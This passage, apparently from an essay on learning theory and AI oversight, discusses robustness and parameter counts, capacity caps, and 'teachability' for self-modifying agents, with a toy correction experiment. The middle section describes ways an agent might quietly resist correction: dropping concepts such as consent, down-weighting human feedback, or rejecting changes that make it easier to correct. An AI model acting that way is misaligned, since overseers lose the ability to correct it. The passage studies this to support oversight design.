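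For the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, each with 784 pixels, the rule gives about 47 million parameters. But the pictures vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Using an effective dimension of 15 to 150, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy on these digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, well more than the robust networks of the time had. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

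The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses this restriction for two-layer networks. Training a small network to copy a large one doesn't avoid the requirement.

Bubeck and Sellke cite an earlier result that a class able to fit any labels robustly on n well-separated points must have a VC dimension of at least about nd. A uniform guarantee from n examples needs a VC dimension well below n, so a complexity cap strict enough to provide one would rule out any such class.

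A learner can avoid the conflict by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that the theorem doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and that experiments confirm early stopping helps. A capped learner that doesn't fit noisy labels could therefore be small and smooth. The theorem is an argument against combining a tight cap with a demand for a near-perfect fit. It gives only a minimum size, so it doesn't show that every large network is robust.

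### Room for correction

A learner also needs enough capacity to take in corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, who proposed the capacity cap, also call for a lower limit in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any series of permitted changes to itself, it can still learn from new human feedback and apply the lesson to new cases.

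They describe several ways an agent could lose this ability while still behaving well. It could discard a concept such as consent because the concept doesn't help with its tasks, and would then treat corrections about consent as isolated exceptions. It could give less and less weight to human feedback in its own update rule. Or its procedure for approving changes could start to reject any change that would make the agent easier to correct.

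Too much capacity is also a problem in their account. If the hypothesis class is very rich and people supply only a few corrections, the agent can memorize them as special cases without changing its general behaviour. An overseer therefore needs to set both a maximum capacity that depends on the number of corrections and a minimum that leaves enough capacity to learn them.

Wang and colleagues propose setting the floor with a protected reserve that the agent can't use for its ordinary work, such as part of an adapter that only human corrections may change. The overseer could set aside 4 of the repair agent's 16 kilobytes of program changes for this. They also propose testing teachability by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes in new cases. An overseer could run this test on a system of any size, with or without a cap.

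An experiment compared two learners on an artificial classification task. The first stopped training when its step mass, the total size of its training steps, reached 2.40, and the second continued to 5.76. Both then received the same corrections.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
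| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement after correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Improvement per unit of parameter change | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

The averages differ in the direction Wang and colleagues predict. The learner that continued had almost twice the gap and improved 12% less after correction, while its accuracy stayed about the same. But the reported spreads overlap for both results, and the difference in improvement is only 0.0006, less than a fifth of either spread. Comparing the two learners run by run might show a clearer effect.

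The experiment, which Wang and colleagues describe as a toy illustration, also doesn't test a capacity cap, because both learners had the same hypothesis class throughout. It limits how far training goes, as the step-mass bound does. It doesn't test whether a learner with a larger class is harder to correct, or the value of a protected reserve.

### A cap in a growing world

The big-world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, holds that for many problems the world is far larger than any agent acting in it. Such an agent can never learn everything relevant, so it has to keep adapting to the part of the world it currently faces. An open-ended learner is in this position almost by definition.

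A fixed cap restricts such a learner more as time goes on. Suppose the repair agent may store 128,000 bits of changes and each new kind of repair takes 2,000 bits to learn, so it can hold 64 kinds at once. If it has met 1,000 kinds, it can handle only 6.4% of them, and it must discard one to learn another. Losing repair methods that nobody uses any more may be acceptable, but it is dangerous to lose a precaution that the agent rarely needs, such as checking for a backup before it deletes a database.

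Replacing old knowledge also requires plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which deep networks tend to lose gradually as they train on one task after another. Rao and colleagues summarize research by Dohare and colleagues (2024) and others on this loss of plasticity. Researchers have linked it to units that stop responding, growing parameters and changes in the curvature of the loss function. Dohare and colleagues maintained plasticity by continually resetting some units to random values.

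Wang and colleagues treat this loss as a safety problem, since a network that can no longer learn can't learn from corrections either. They suggest adding fresh adapter capacity as one repair, but this would exceed a strict cap unless the overseer had kept some capacity in reserve. Resetting units stays within the cap, but it could erase a safeguard stored in them. If the learner chooses which units to reset, the overseer has to control that choice as well.

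Raising the cap as the data grows would relieve some of this pressure. With the constant in the classical bound again set to 1, an error radius of 0.1 allows a VC dimension of about one hundredth of the number of examples.

The size of a complexity cap depends on which data the overseer counts. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks a day and people check 1,000 of them for harmful conduct. After a year, a cap based on all the tasks would allow a VC dimension of about 3.65 million, but a cap based on the checked ones would allow only about 3,650. Only the checked tasks count toward a guarantee about conduct, so a learner under such a cap can expand only as fast as people can judge what it does. *Structural Risk Minimization* ties the system's search to the amount of moral data in the same way, and Wang and colleagues compare capacity with the amount of corrective feedback.

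Even this cap stops rising if old checks go out of date. If the agent's tasks change so quickly that checks stay relevant for only 90 days, there are never more than 90,000 usable examples, and the cap levels off at a VC dimension of about 900. To raise it further, people would have to check more tasks each day, or the agent would have to move on to new kinds of task more slowly.
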